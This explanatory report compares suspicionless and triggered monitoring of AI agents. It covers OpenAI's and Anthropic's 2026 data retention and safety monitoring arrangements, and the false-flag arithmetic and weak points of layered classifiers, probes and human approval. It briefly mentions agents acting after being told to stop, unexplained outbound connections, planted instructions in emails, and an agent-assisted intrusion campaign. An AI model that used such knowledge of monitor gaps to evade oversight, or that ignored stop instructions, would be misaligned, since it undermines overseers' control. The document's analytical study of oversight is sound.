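# Suspicionless versus triggered monitoring of deployed AI agents and their users

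## What does it mean to monitor an AI agent with or without suspicion?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The company that runs the model (the provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic) can log what the agent and its user do and search that log for signs of crime, misuse or malfunction. Suspicionless monitoring covers everyone, or a random sample, with no reason to suspect any one of them. Triggered monitoring starts, or goes deeper, only when a stated fact about a particular case (the trigger) gives reason for it. Governments have long faced the same choice when they test employees for drugs or stop cars at checkpoints, and over decades judges have worked out reasons on both sides. Those reasons are useful here even though the rulings mostly do not bind companies.

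Law firms illustrate the problem well because they hold other people's secrets and have begun to give work to agents. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) now covers agents, at the request of the state's Supreme Court. The law firm Wilson Elser's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance on AI Use* lists document review, pleadings, discovery responses and client intake among the jobs an agent can do without continuous prompting.

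Suppose a small law firm uses an AI agent to sort a client's emails for a lawsuit. The firm is the provider's business customer, and the lawyer who typed the instructions is the user. After sorting four hundred emails, the agent runs a command that would open a connection to a server with no evident link to the task. The agent may simply need extra software to read an old file format. One of the emails may contain text planted to redirect any agent that reads it. The lawyer may have asked for the connection, or the agent may be doing something that nobody wanted. To tell which, someone has to look at the agent record, the log of the task's instructions, reasoning, tool use and results. That record is full of the client's confidential information, which raises the question of who may see it and when.

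### Five stages

"Monitoring" loosely covers five activities. The provider keeps the record. Software scans it and may attach a flag, which marks the case as possibly harmful. A person reads the record. The provider acts by blocking the connection, stopping the agent or suspending the firm's account. Finally, the provider may make a referral, passing the case to the police or another authority.

Courts that deal with state surveillance have similarly had to divide monitoring into stages. The European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) concerned the bulk interception of communications by British intelligence. The British government argued that the only meaningful interference with privacy came when someone selected a communication for examination. The court instead saw a gradual process in which the interference increases. The Information Law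 and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) sets out the four steps the court distinguished: initial retention, the application of selectors (search terms), examination by analysts, and later use and sharing. Monitoring by an AI provider needs a separate stage for action because the provider, unlike an intelligence service tapping a cable, has customer accounts it can suspend.

The choice between "everyone" and "only on a trigger" comes up at every stage.

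| Stage | Without suspicion | Only on a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the record | The provider stores every task of every customer for a fixed period | The provider deletes each record when the task ends, unless something in it gives reason to keep it |
| Automated scanning | Software checks every task, or a random sample | Software checks a task only once the agent tries to use the network |
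| Human reading | Staff read a random sample of records | Someone opens the law firm's record because the scanner flagged the connection |
| Action against the account or agent | A rule blocks unfamiliar servers for all agents | The provider stops this agent, or suspends this firm, because of what it found |
| Referral | The provider hands over records in bulk | The provider passes on one case because of evidence about that case |

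Whether a provider's monitoring is suspicionless depends on the stage, because it can be suspicionless at one stage and triggered at another. For example, a provider can scan every task of every customer and still forbid its staff to open a record until the scanner flags it. Under that arrangement, software scans the law firm's files all day, but no person sees them before the connection attempt.

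Scanning can also lead to action without a human reading anything in between. *AgentPrivArena* (2026) describes one such system, *AgentPrivAudit*. After each batch of files the agent reads, one component updates an inventory of the information the agent now holds. Before the agent sends anything, another component compares the proposed transmission with that inventory and decides whether to pass, abstract or block it. In the law firm's case, the system would check every outgoing message, innocent or not, and stop only some.

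The alert can also go to someone other than the provider. The design in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) intercepts an agent's requests to outside services, tracks which private data each request would disclose, and asks the user to permit any new disclosure. The lawyer would then get the question, and the provider might never learn of it. This improves privacy if the agent has gone astray, but it doesn't help if the lawyer is the wrongdoer, because a dishonest user will approve the disclosure.

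The first of the five stages limits what the others can do. Nobody can read a record that the provider has deleted, however good the trigger. But a provider that keeps everything can respond to a trigger in June by reading what the firm did in January, when nobody suspected it of anything.

### The agent and the user

Agents are unusually easy to record. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design them to produce detailed records of their own activity, which no one can do with a human employee. The research tool described in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) logs the system prompt (the standing instructions), the complete context assembled before each call to the model, every tool call, and every change to the agent's memory or the files in its workspace. The agent cannot see the logging software.

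A junior lawyer could justifiably resent a recorder like that, but the agent has at most a weak claim to privacy. It has no family or medical history to protect, and the people who rely on it have strong reasons to know what it did.

But "the complete context" of this task is the client's emails, so watching the agent closely means copying the private material of people who do have a claim to privacy. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine, where an agent capable of catastrophic error must be open to audit, but the audit trail may contain intimate facts about patients. Researchers who publish agent logs can mostly avoid this problem. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for tracing failures in multi-agent systems, the researchers collected logs only from controlled runs on public tasks, used a browser with no personal history, filtered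 out possible identifiers and then inspected every log by hand. A provider serving a working law firm can't avoid it this way, because the agent has to work with confidential files.

A provider can monitor the agent separately from the user by looking only at the agent's actions, until someone asks who was responsible for one of them. Software can detect a connection to a strange server without understanding any of the client's correspondence. But an agent on a user's machine typically acts with that user's privileges, as *AgentSpy* (2026) notes, so a connection the lawyer ordered can look the same from outside as one the agent made on its own. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found a similar gap in the logs that agent developers keep, where a tool history may show that a message went out without showing which user request authorised the recipient. To find out whether the lawyer was responsible,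 someone has to read what the lawyer asked for, and perhaps the email that came just before the attempt, and at that point the inquiry into the agent becomes an inquiry into the user.

More logging does not solve this. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that rich logs can expose user content, passwords and private records to developers and auditors who do not need them. It asks for limits on what logs are used for, who can see them and how long they are kept, along with a way to extract only the evidence a dispute requires. The agent's own log is also incomplete. According to *AgentSpy*, it contains the agent's reasoning, actions and tool outputs, but does not show what the programs that the agent launched did. If the law firm's agent ran a script, the best evidence of where the script tried to connect may be in the firm's own network logs. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) accordingly expects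 activity logs to be held by both the company that runs the agent and the outside tools and services that the agent uses.

### The vocabulary of searches

American law has a developed set of terms for deciding who may look at private material and when. They come from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. The Supreme Court discussed most of them in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026).

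A *search* here means a government intrusion on something a person seeks to keep private, where society accepts that expectation of privacy as reasonable. Police who search for evidence of a crime generally need a *warrant*, an order from a neutral judge or magistrate. A warrant requires *probable cause*, a fair probability that evidence of a crime will turn up in the place searched. It must also state what officers may search and what they are looking for, a requirement called *particularity* that is meant to prevent rummaging. *Reasonable suspicion*, a lower standard than probable cause, is enough for some lesser intrusions. It requires specific facts that an officer can put into words and that point to a particular person.

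If the police wanted the law firm's agent record, one odd connection attempt would likely fall short of probable cause, since missing software explains it about as well as theft does. It might support reasonable suspicion, though it isn't clear who the suspect would be. A warrant for that one task's log would be far more particular than a warrant for everything the firm had ever typed.

*Chatrie* also shows what happens when a search moves through stages. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police obtained a warrant for Google's location data on every phone within 150 metres during the hour around the robbery. Google handed over anonymous data on 19 users. The police narrowed the list to nine and got an extra hour of location data for each, with no geographic limit. They then narrowed it to three and received those users' names. The Court held that obtaining the data was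 a search. It left to a lower court whether the warrant had met the requirements of probable cause and particularity at each step.

Justice Jackson's concurring opinion would have gone further. The warrant said only that officers would "attempt to narrow down the list" and gave no criteria for doing so. The officers had first asked for the fuller data on all 19, and dropped the request only because Google insisted. Staged monitoring of AI agents and their users likewise protects people only if someone has decided beforehand what moves a case from one stage to the next.

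The majority opinion repeats another old rule that applies well beyond policing: "a search is not to be made legal by what it turns up". If an employee of the provider opens the law firm's record out of curiosity and finds a fraud, the discovery does not make opening the record proper, because that depends on what the employee knew before looking.

These rules bind only governments. A provider that scans the firm's files for its own purposes does not conduct a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, however thorough the scan, unless it is acting for the government. The amendment's case law is still useful to a provider because courts have thought hard about the same decision.

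### What agreeing to the terms settles

The provider can answer any complaint from the firm by pointing out that the firm agreed to the monitoring. Nearly every online service has terms that permit some monitoring. Under one set of terms, which a court quoted in an opinion excerpted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the company "may" report illegal content to the authorities and "will share" users' information with law enforcement where the law requires it.

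Judges disagree about how much such terms reduce users' legal protection. Kerr (2024), in *Terms of Service and Fourth Amendment Rights*, reported that many courts in the previous five years had read them as a surrender of Fourth Amendment rights. Kerr thinks those courts are wrong, because the rights hold against the government and a contract with a company does little to change them. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that a fraud defendant named Heppner could not keep confidential the reports on defence strategy he had prepared with Anthropic's Claude, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure to government authorities. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, accept the result but reject that part of the reasoning, which ties confidentiality to terms "that few users read and no user negotiates". They cite a 2024 appeals court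 ruling that Google's terms did not extinguish a user's expectation of privacy from the government in his emails. The matter is still open for the law firm, because *Heppner* did not decide what happens when a lawyer uses the AI or when the tool is not a public one (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

In *Chatrie*, the government argued that users had consented because they had chosen to turn on Google's location service, which only about a third of account holders had done. The majority was not persuaded, because Google had prompted users repeatedly, had warned some that their phones would not "work correctly" otherwise, and had not said in the prompt how often it would record their position. It added more broadly that people do not give up their privacy against the state "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". Justice Alito argued in dissent that the users had opted in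 by an affirmative act and so could not expect privacy in what they had shared, and Justice Barrett agreed with him on this point. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that the ruling casts serious doubt on applying the dissenters' rule to digital information generally.

These cases concern what the state may do with the results of a provider's scanning, and none of them stops the provider from scanning. But the majority's reasoning in *Chatrie* relies on the idea that agreement means less when refusing is hard, which also holds for private companies. Agents are not yet as hard to avoid as smartphones, which nine in ten Americans own. The law firm could have paralegals sort the emails instead, at the $100 to $200 an hour that Curl and Kshirsagar give as the usual billing rate, but it has less of a choice if its competitors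 have stopped charging for those hours. Changing providers helps only if another provider offers better terms, and access to protective terms is uneven, a concern that Leben raises about the legal profession as a whole in *AI, Confidentiality, and the Stratified Legal Profession*.

Even if the firm chose freely and carefully to accept the provider's terms, the client and the people who wrote to the client did not sign them, and their words are in the record too. The firm also cannot tell from a clause saying the provider "may review" content whether a person will read its files at random, only after a flag, or never.

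### Three standards

Three standards are useful for comparing monitoring arrangements. The first, *coverage*, is the share of harm that the monitoring catches. A scan of every task might detect the law firm's connection attempt, but monitoring triggered by a complaint would miss it unless someone at the firm noticed first.

*Potential for abuse* is what a dishonest, careless or pressured person could do with the system. A provider's employee who can open any record could read one side's strategy in a lawsuit. An employee who needs a trigger has less freedom, unless the trigger is vague enough to fit any firm the provider dislikes.

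*Legitimacy* is whether those being monitored could reasonably accept the arrangement if they knew how it worked but not whether it would ever single them out. Clicking "I agree" is not enough to establish this, and the test applies to the client as well as the firm. Both might reasonably accept software that checks every outgoing connection if a person opens the record only after a flag and reads only the part around the attempted connection. They could just as reasonably refuse to let the provider's staff browse the files at will, even if browsing would catch a few more wrongdoers.

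## How do AI providers monitor their customers' traffic today?

OpenAI and Anthropic both use software to scan the requests that customers send to their models, without needing a reason to suspect anyone. Their arrangements differ in how long the text is kept, where it is stored and when a person may read it. Under the strictest terms available to business customers, called zero data retention, the provider deletes prompts and answers once it has processed a request. In 2026 the two companies took different positions on whether they could still offer those terms for their most capable models.

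### The dispute over retention

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its strongest models. It now keeps every prompt to these models and every output for 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The rule first applied to Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5, a generally available version of the same model with extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now also lists versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both. The rule also applies on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. Older Claude models keep their previous terms.

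Anthropic predicted in a risk report that the move would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes the report. Regulated industries had the most trouble with the move. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a business that lets another company hold its data may have to notify all its own customers and update its contracts. Some businesses, like the law firm sorting its client's emails, also work under strict rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports.

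On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across related requests while the text stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that would store the text on its own servers, encrypted with the customer's keys. In both versions, when the software finds a risk, OpenAI receives a signal identifying the type of activity, but its staff do not receive the text.

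Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September, a system that lets customers keep the stored text of their traffic in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and sends any flags to the customer. Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal applications.

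By December 2026 customers could use both systems, but neither was standard. OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in phases on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide by the consultancy Convective. By late November OpenAI's developer documentation listed it as an option for customers who get approval and set up their own storage. The documentation also cited the technical white paper that OpenAI had promised in August. Anthropic opened its system to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November, according to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026). The beta worked on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, with support for Microsoft's Foundry planned, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). A business that qualifies for neither the beta nor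 the temporary exemption still uses Fable under the 30-day rule.

### Why the companies want to look across requests

Under ordinary zero data retention, software can check each request as it arrives but cannot compare it with last week's. Both companies argue that this misses some of the most serious misuse. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes how several questions may each look like ordinary research but together amount to an attempted cyberattack. Anthropic says that state-sponsored espionage and data extortion campaigns become visible only across many requests. Pogorelec summarises an operation that Anthropic documented in September, in which an AI agent helped to target about 50 organisations. The agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

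The customer can also be the victim. Anthropic reports cases in which someone stole a business's login details and used its account. The requests then come from a legitimate account, so the theft is detectable only as a change from the business's normal behavior. OpenAI also describes an agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. Detecting this requires monitoring software to process the earlier instruction as well as the later action.

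This is a good argument for remembering something. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, made the same point to the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), saying that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it remembers something over time. But the argument does not establish that the provider must hold the memory, or that its staff must be able to read it. Anthropic's own September design separates those questions. Neither company's announcement gives a figure for how much misuse monitoring over time catches that request-by-request scanning would miss. Anthropic's announcement also doesn't specify how long data must be stored, only that detection needs data from "a meaningful period of time".

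The two companies also retain different amounts of data. Anthropic's 30-day rule covers all prompts and outputs, so the first stage of its monitoring, keeping the record, is fully suspicionless. According to Convective's account of OpenAI's implementation guide, Private Safety Processing saves a prompt and its response only when a safety classifier (software that sorts text into harmful and harmless) refers the exchange or a sampling policy selects it.

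Selective storage is better for privacy, since most of the law firm's work would leave no safety record. But it may reduce coverage, because harmful requests can appear innocent one at a time, which was the reason for looking across them. A classifier will not refer a request it classifies as innocent, so that request is stored only if it is in the sample. How much this matters depends on how readily the classifier refers borderline cases and how large the sample is.

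### What each tier allows

OpenAI sells access to its models through an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests. OpenAI's documentation describes six arrangements for this traffic. The table lists them alongside Anthropic's two main arrangements for Fable.

| Arrangement | Text kept | Automated scanning | Who may read | Trigger for reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: default logs | Prompts and responses, usually for up to 30 days | API traffic generally | No limit stated | None stated |
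| OpenAI: Modified Abuse Monitoring | None in the abuse logs, with rare exceptions for images and files; some features store working data | Each request separately | Staff have no logged text to read, apart from those exceptions | Suspected child abuse image |
| OpenAI: zero data retention | As above, and the main text endpoints cannot store responses | Each request separately | No OpenAI staff, apart from the image exception | Suspected child abuse image |
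| OpenAI: zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Flagged or sampled exchanges, encrypted in the customer's storage for 30 days | Each request, and patterns across related ones | The customer; OpenAI staff see an alert's category and severity | An alert |
| OpenAI: Private Retention | Customer content in encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure | Automated safety review | No OpenAI staff by default | A legal requirement, or a suspected child abuse image |
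| OpenAI: Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag | Requests to the affected models | OpenAI staff | A flag |
| Anthropic: 30-day rule | All prompts and outputs | Each request, and patterns across them | A small set of approved reviewers | For example, a flag |
| Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Traffic data in the customer's cloud account | A rolling window of traffic | The customer's staff | A flag |

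OpenAI's default is the loosest of these. The company can keep the logs longer than 30 days if the law requires it or if it judges this reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. In its description of the logs, OpenAI does not say what would lead an employee to open one.

Anthropic's description of its 30-day rule is more specific. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. Reviewers must use a controlled access path, and the system logs each access in a record they cannot suppress or change. After 30 days, the company automatically deletes the data unless its software has flagged the conversation or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. The weak point is the trigger for access, because Anthropic gives an automated flag only as an example. Reviewers may therefore gain access on other grounds that a customer cannot check.

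Customers choose the other OpenAI tiers, but OpenAI decides when the last two apply. It reserves the right to bar a particular customer from using a given model with zero data retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring. Under Private Retention (formerly "Eyes Off"), it then stores that customer's content but does not let its staff see it. OpenAI may apply Safety Retention only if it finds this "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". Staff may then read the content that classifiers flag, and retention of all other content does not change.

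Safety Retention is therefore triggered monitoring with two thresholds, one for the customer and another for the exchange. OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand. This protects an honest business from secret scrutiny and gives it time to take its confidential work elsewhere, but it also gives a dishonest business time to leave. OpenAI cannot review the customer's earlier requests because it did not store them.

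OpenAI scans the images and files its customers submit for child sexual abuse material, whatever their data retention terms. If a classifier detects a possible case, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review, even under zero data retention. American law requires the company to report apparent material of this kind, so the review can lead to a referral.

### What the agent leaves elsewhere

Zero data retention has another limit for agents, unrelated to suspicion. OpenAI's endpoint for agents, the address to which customers' software sends agent tasks, stores working data until someone deletes it. Zero data retention, Private Retention and Safety Retention do not cover that endpoint. The same is true of the endpoint that stores ongoing conversations. A customer can still build an agent on endpoints that are covered, but turning on zero data retention for the whole organisation does not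 change what the other endpoints store.

Agents also send data to outside tools. OpenAI warns that data sent to a third-party tool server is subject to the third party's retention policy, and Anthropic says its zero data retention may not cover what other websites process during a web search. If the law firm's agent looks up a name from the client's emails, the search company may keep the query long after the AI provider has deleted its copy. The firm would need to trace every service the agent uses before it could tell the client how much of the record is still stored.

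### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards sends its alerts, which Anthropic calls Safety Cases, to the customer. According to Pogorelec, the alerts contain neither prompts nor responses. The customer's security team looks up the flagged transcripts in its own storage and reports back to Anthropic.

Alerting the law firm works well if a thief is using its login, because the firm wants the thief out and knows which staff should be working at that hour. It probably works if a paralegal is misusing the agent, although a firm worried about its reputation may prefer to handle the matter quietly. If the lawyer who runs the firm is misusing the agent, it fails for the same reason as asking the user to approve disclosures, and the alert also tips off the suspect that the software has detected something.

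During the temporary return of zero data retention, Anthropic has also continued to apply its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems to all traffic, and it may withdraw the arrangement from customers in response to misuse. Such classifiers can stop a plainly harmful request, whoever sends it. But the new system is meant to find misuse that single requests do not reveal, and in those cases Anthropic's staff depend on the customer's account of what happened. In its announcement, Anthropic does not explain what it does if a customer ignores a flag or reports falsely.

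OpenAI keeps more leverage because, under Private Safety Processing, it receives the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide on enforcement. A dishonest customer therefore cannot hide a warning from it. But the system can harm honest customers, because OpenAI's staff may have to decide whether to suspend an account without reading what its user wrote. A business that wants to clear its name may have to hand over the text that the system was meant to keep private. The law firm, for example, could have to choose between losing its account and disclosing its client's confidences.

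In August, Gogia said Anthropic and OpenAI differed over who holds the evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Two weeks later, Anthropic went further than OpenAI by sending the alert to the customer as well. This may be reasonable for large banks, which have compliance departments, regulators and a great deal to lose. Approving customers in advance also screens out some wrongdoers, but it doesn't stop a criminal who has stolen an approved customer's credentials.

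Keeping the logs in the customer's own cloud suits small businesses less well. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to provide staff to review the alerts. Anthropic charges nothing for the safeguards, but customers who hold the data pay their cloud company to store and move it. A bank can give the alerts to its existing security team, but at a firm with five lawyers they may go to whoever set up the account, and there may be nobody else to check that person's work.

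### "Staff cannot see it"

OpenAI's and Anthropic's privacy promises mostly restrict which people can see customers' data. Convective points to the word "personnel" in OpenAI's commitment, which leaves automated systems free to process the content. Critics say the same of Anthropic. MindStudio's *Anthropic's Zero Data Retention* objects that companies may store their own Claude data under the new system "but Anthropic still reads it". The Stack notes that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor.

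The objection's description is accurate. Software that searches text for a pattern has to process that text in readable form at some point, and the customer has to give it continuing access. Encryption keys protect the stored copy from a thief or a curious employee, which is a real benefit whether or not a machine's reading intrudes on anyone, but they do not restrict what the scanner looks for. A provider that searches for cyberattacks today could search the same traffic for something else tomorrow without any employee opening a file.

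The promises also vary in strength. If customer-managed keys are on, OpenAI cannot decrypt Private Safety Processing's records with its own key alone. Under Private Retention, OpenAI holds the logs itself and excludes human review "unless required by applicable law". That exception suggests that OpenAI could open the logs if a court ordered it to, so the barrier is at least partly a policy rather than a technical limit. On Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud company runs Anthropic's safeguards and the data stays within that company's environment, so the customer has to trust Amazon's or Google's systems.

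Engineers are working on ways for customers to verify what the software does. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's private infrastructure team, discusses confidential computing, which processes data inside protected hardware that the machine's operator cannot inspect, and remote attestation, which gives outsiders cryptographic evidence of which program is running. Together they could let customers test a provider's claim that its staff do not look at their data. Tetali counts software updates, appeals and incidents among the open challenges. Updates matter a lot because proof about last month's scanner does not apply to its replacement. Even perfect proof of which program is running would help the law firm only if someone it trusted had examined that program and could explain what it flags.

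### Why businesses get more than consumers

None of the new protections cover users of consumer products. Anthropic's June rule changed nothing for subscribers to Claude Free, Pro, Max or Ultra, because the company already kept their conversations. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reported in September that non-enterprise subscribers would remain under the June policy when they used Mythos-class models. OpenAI's system also excludes ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which never had zero data retention.

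Some of the difference has a practical justification. Anthropic can send a bank's alerts to a security team separate from the employee under suspicion, whereas a consumer's alert would go to the person who triggered it. Banks and hospitals also cannot use a product whose terms conflict with their legal duties.

Bargaining power is the other part of the explanation. Anthropic designed its system with more than 100 customers, and talked to a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. It earns most of its revenue from businesses, PYMNTS noted, and was preparing to go public while competing with OpenAI for the same customers. A person who asks a chatbot about a diagnosis or a divorce may have as much to keep private as a bank does, but lacks a bank's power to negotiate with the provider.

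The practical justification also explains only part of the difference. It explains why a provider would not rely on consumers to investigate themselves, but not why consumers could not have something like Private Retention, where the provider stores encrypted logs, software scans them, and staff do not read them unless the law requires it. That arrangement does not require the customer to have a security team. It would make flags harder to check and appeals harder to decide, and these difficulties could be considerable across a very large number of consumer accounts. Whether they outweigh the privacy gained depends as much on error rates as on principle.

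Small professional practices fall between the two groups. Anthropic lets certain products built on Claude extend zero data retention to their own eligible business customers, so the law firm might get it through a legal software supplier without negotiating with Anthropic. If a lawyer pastes the same emails into a personal subscription, the consumer terms apply to the client's information as well as the lawyer's.

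## How much does scanning everything catch, and whom does it flag by mistake?

A scanner that checks every agent session can catch most of the harm its developers trained it to recognise, but most of the sessions it flags will probably be harmless. Harmful sessions are rare, so even a very low error rate across millions of innocent sessions produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

Three numbers determine how much a flag is worth. The base rate *p* is the share of all sessions that are in fact harmful. The detection rate *t* is the share of harmful sessions that the scanner flags, and the false-flag rate *f* is the share of harmless sessions that it flags. Together they give the precision, the share of flagged sessions that are in fact harmful:

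precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Precision is the number of harmful sessions the scanner flags divided by the total number of sessions it flags. It corresponds to the hit rate at a road checkpoint. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of AI agents, uses the same formula to correct for test sets that contain far more harm than real traffic does.

Suppose a provider runs 10 million agent sessions a day and 100 of them are harmful. These figures are invented, and the whole section uses the same example. The scanner flags 95% of harmful sessions and 0.5% of harmless ones. It produces 95 true flags and about 50,000 false ones a day, a precision of 0.19%. A reviewer would read more than 500 flagged records, on average, for each harmful one.

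A better detection rate would hardly change this. Perfect detection would add only five true flags to the 50,000 false ones. Cutting the false-flag rate by 90% would remove 45,000 false flags, but precision would still be only about 2%.

When most runs in a test set are failures, the results can hide how many of a detector's flags would be wrong if failures were rare. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector of agent failures on airline and retail tasks. In the test set, 87% of runs were failures, and precision, the share of flagged runs that had failed, was 97% or higher. When set to flag 10% of good runs, the detector caught 63% of failures. At that setting, precision would be 25% if one run in twenty failed and 6% if one in a hundred did. The paper recommends setting the threshold by the number of alerts a team can handle.

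### Scanning in layers

Providers reduce false flags by scanning in layers. A check that uses little compute runs on everything, a second check that uses more runs on whatever the first one flags, and people read only what is left. Suppose the provider in the example adds a second check that confirms 90% of the harmful sessions it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. About 86 true flags and 500 false ones remain, and precision rises to nearly 15%, so about one in seven of the sessions people review is harmful. However, the second check also discards nine or ten harmful sessions that the first had caught.

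The low-compute check is now often an activation probe, a very small classifier that reads the values a model computes internally as it processes text. Because the model has already computed these values, the probe adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

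Anthropic's work also shows why the compute used by the first check matters. In an earlier version of its system, a small separate model screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. The screening accounted for 77% of the total compute because it ran on everything. In the final version, a probe does the screening. Anthropic tested that version on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, looking for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with the 0.38% Anthropic had reported for its first system. That first system needed 23% more compute than the model alone, while Anthropic says the new one needs about 1% more.

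Flagging 0.05% of queries is a low rate, but at 10 million queries a day it would still mean 5,000 daily flags. The rate also doesn't measure how much harm the system missed. To test that, Anthropic relied on people paid to attack the system, who made about 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness.

Monitoring layers can be combined in different ways. In Anthropic's system, the final score is a weighted average of the scores from the probe and the more expensive classifier, with slightly more weight on the probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind design that relies on the probe alone when its score is very high or very low and runs a larger model only for scores in between. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the larger model, this combination had a lower error score than Flash alone at about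 a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Using Flash more often than in the best setting made the results worse. If the probe wrongly gives someone a very high score in the Google design, the larger model never runs and so cannot correct the mistake.

Investigating what an agent did takes much more computing power than classifying its messages. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a system in which classifiers run on every token and escalate concerns to automated investigators, which review the agent's tool use, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If a critical security breach looks likely, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false. From internal research, OpenAI estimated the overhead at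 roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say what share of its total computing it monitors. In September, OpenAI extended a similar system to all outside use of its GPT-6 Astra model with tools, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Monitoring can seem to slow a model very little when the monitor runs on extra hardware. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe at the AI company Reflection AI that slowed the model's output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. But the probe had its own graphics processor, in addition to the four that ran the model. When it shared one of those four, the slowdown was 4.8%.

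### What the later layers lose

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can use a classifier to approve or block its commands in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fast filter blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding a slower stage, in which the same model reasons about the actions the filter flagged, reduced this to 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17% on a small test set of 52 real cases.

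Something similar happens in network security, where software sifts through alerts about possible intrusions. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), several systems that ended with a Gemini model had few false alarms because the model threw out alerts, including some for real attacks. Its review lowered detection from 53% to between 30% and 41%. A better-designed system with the newer Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 13.3 a day to 3.3 without losing any attack the earlier stage had found. So the loss isn't inevitable, but a provider that reports only a falling false-flag rate may be hiding it.

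Human approval is the last check, and people make mistakes too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or refused the agent's commands. The researchers replaced one of these commands with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts.

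These testers were busy with something else, and a trained reviewer who reads flagged records all day should do better. But the decline over a session probably has a lot to do with how rarely a prompt deserved a refusal, and a reviewer with 500 false flags for every true one would face the same problem. This is a reason to care about precision even if reviewers had unlimited time. Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as harmful. When human annotators for *PreAct-Bench* rated agents' behaviour from 0 to 5, their agreement averaged 0.469 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

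### When both checks make the same mistakes

The 15% precision in the example depends on the assumption that the two checks' errors are independent. For harmless sessions, this means the second check is no more likely to flag a session that the first check flagged than one it cleared.

The two checks often make the same mistakes. Suppose the law firm's case is about a data breach, so the emails its agent sorts are full of stolen passwords and descriptions of the attack. If the first check flags those emails, the second may well flag them too. If the second check wrongly confirms 20% of the harmless sessions it receives, instead of 1%, then 10,000 false flags remain each day and precision drops below 1%. If the two checks made exactly the same mistakes, all 50,000 would remain.

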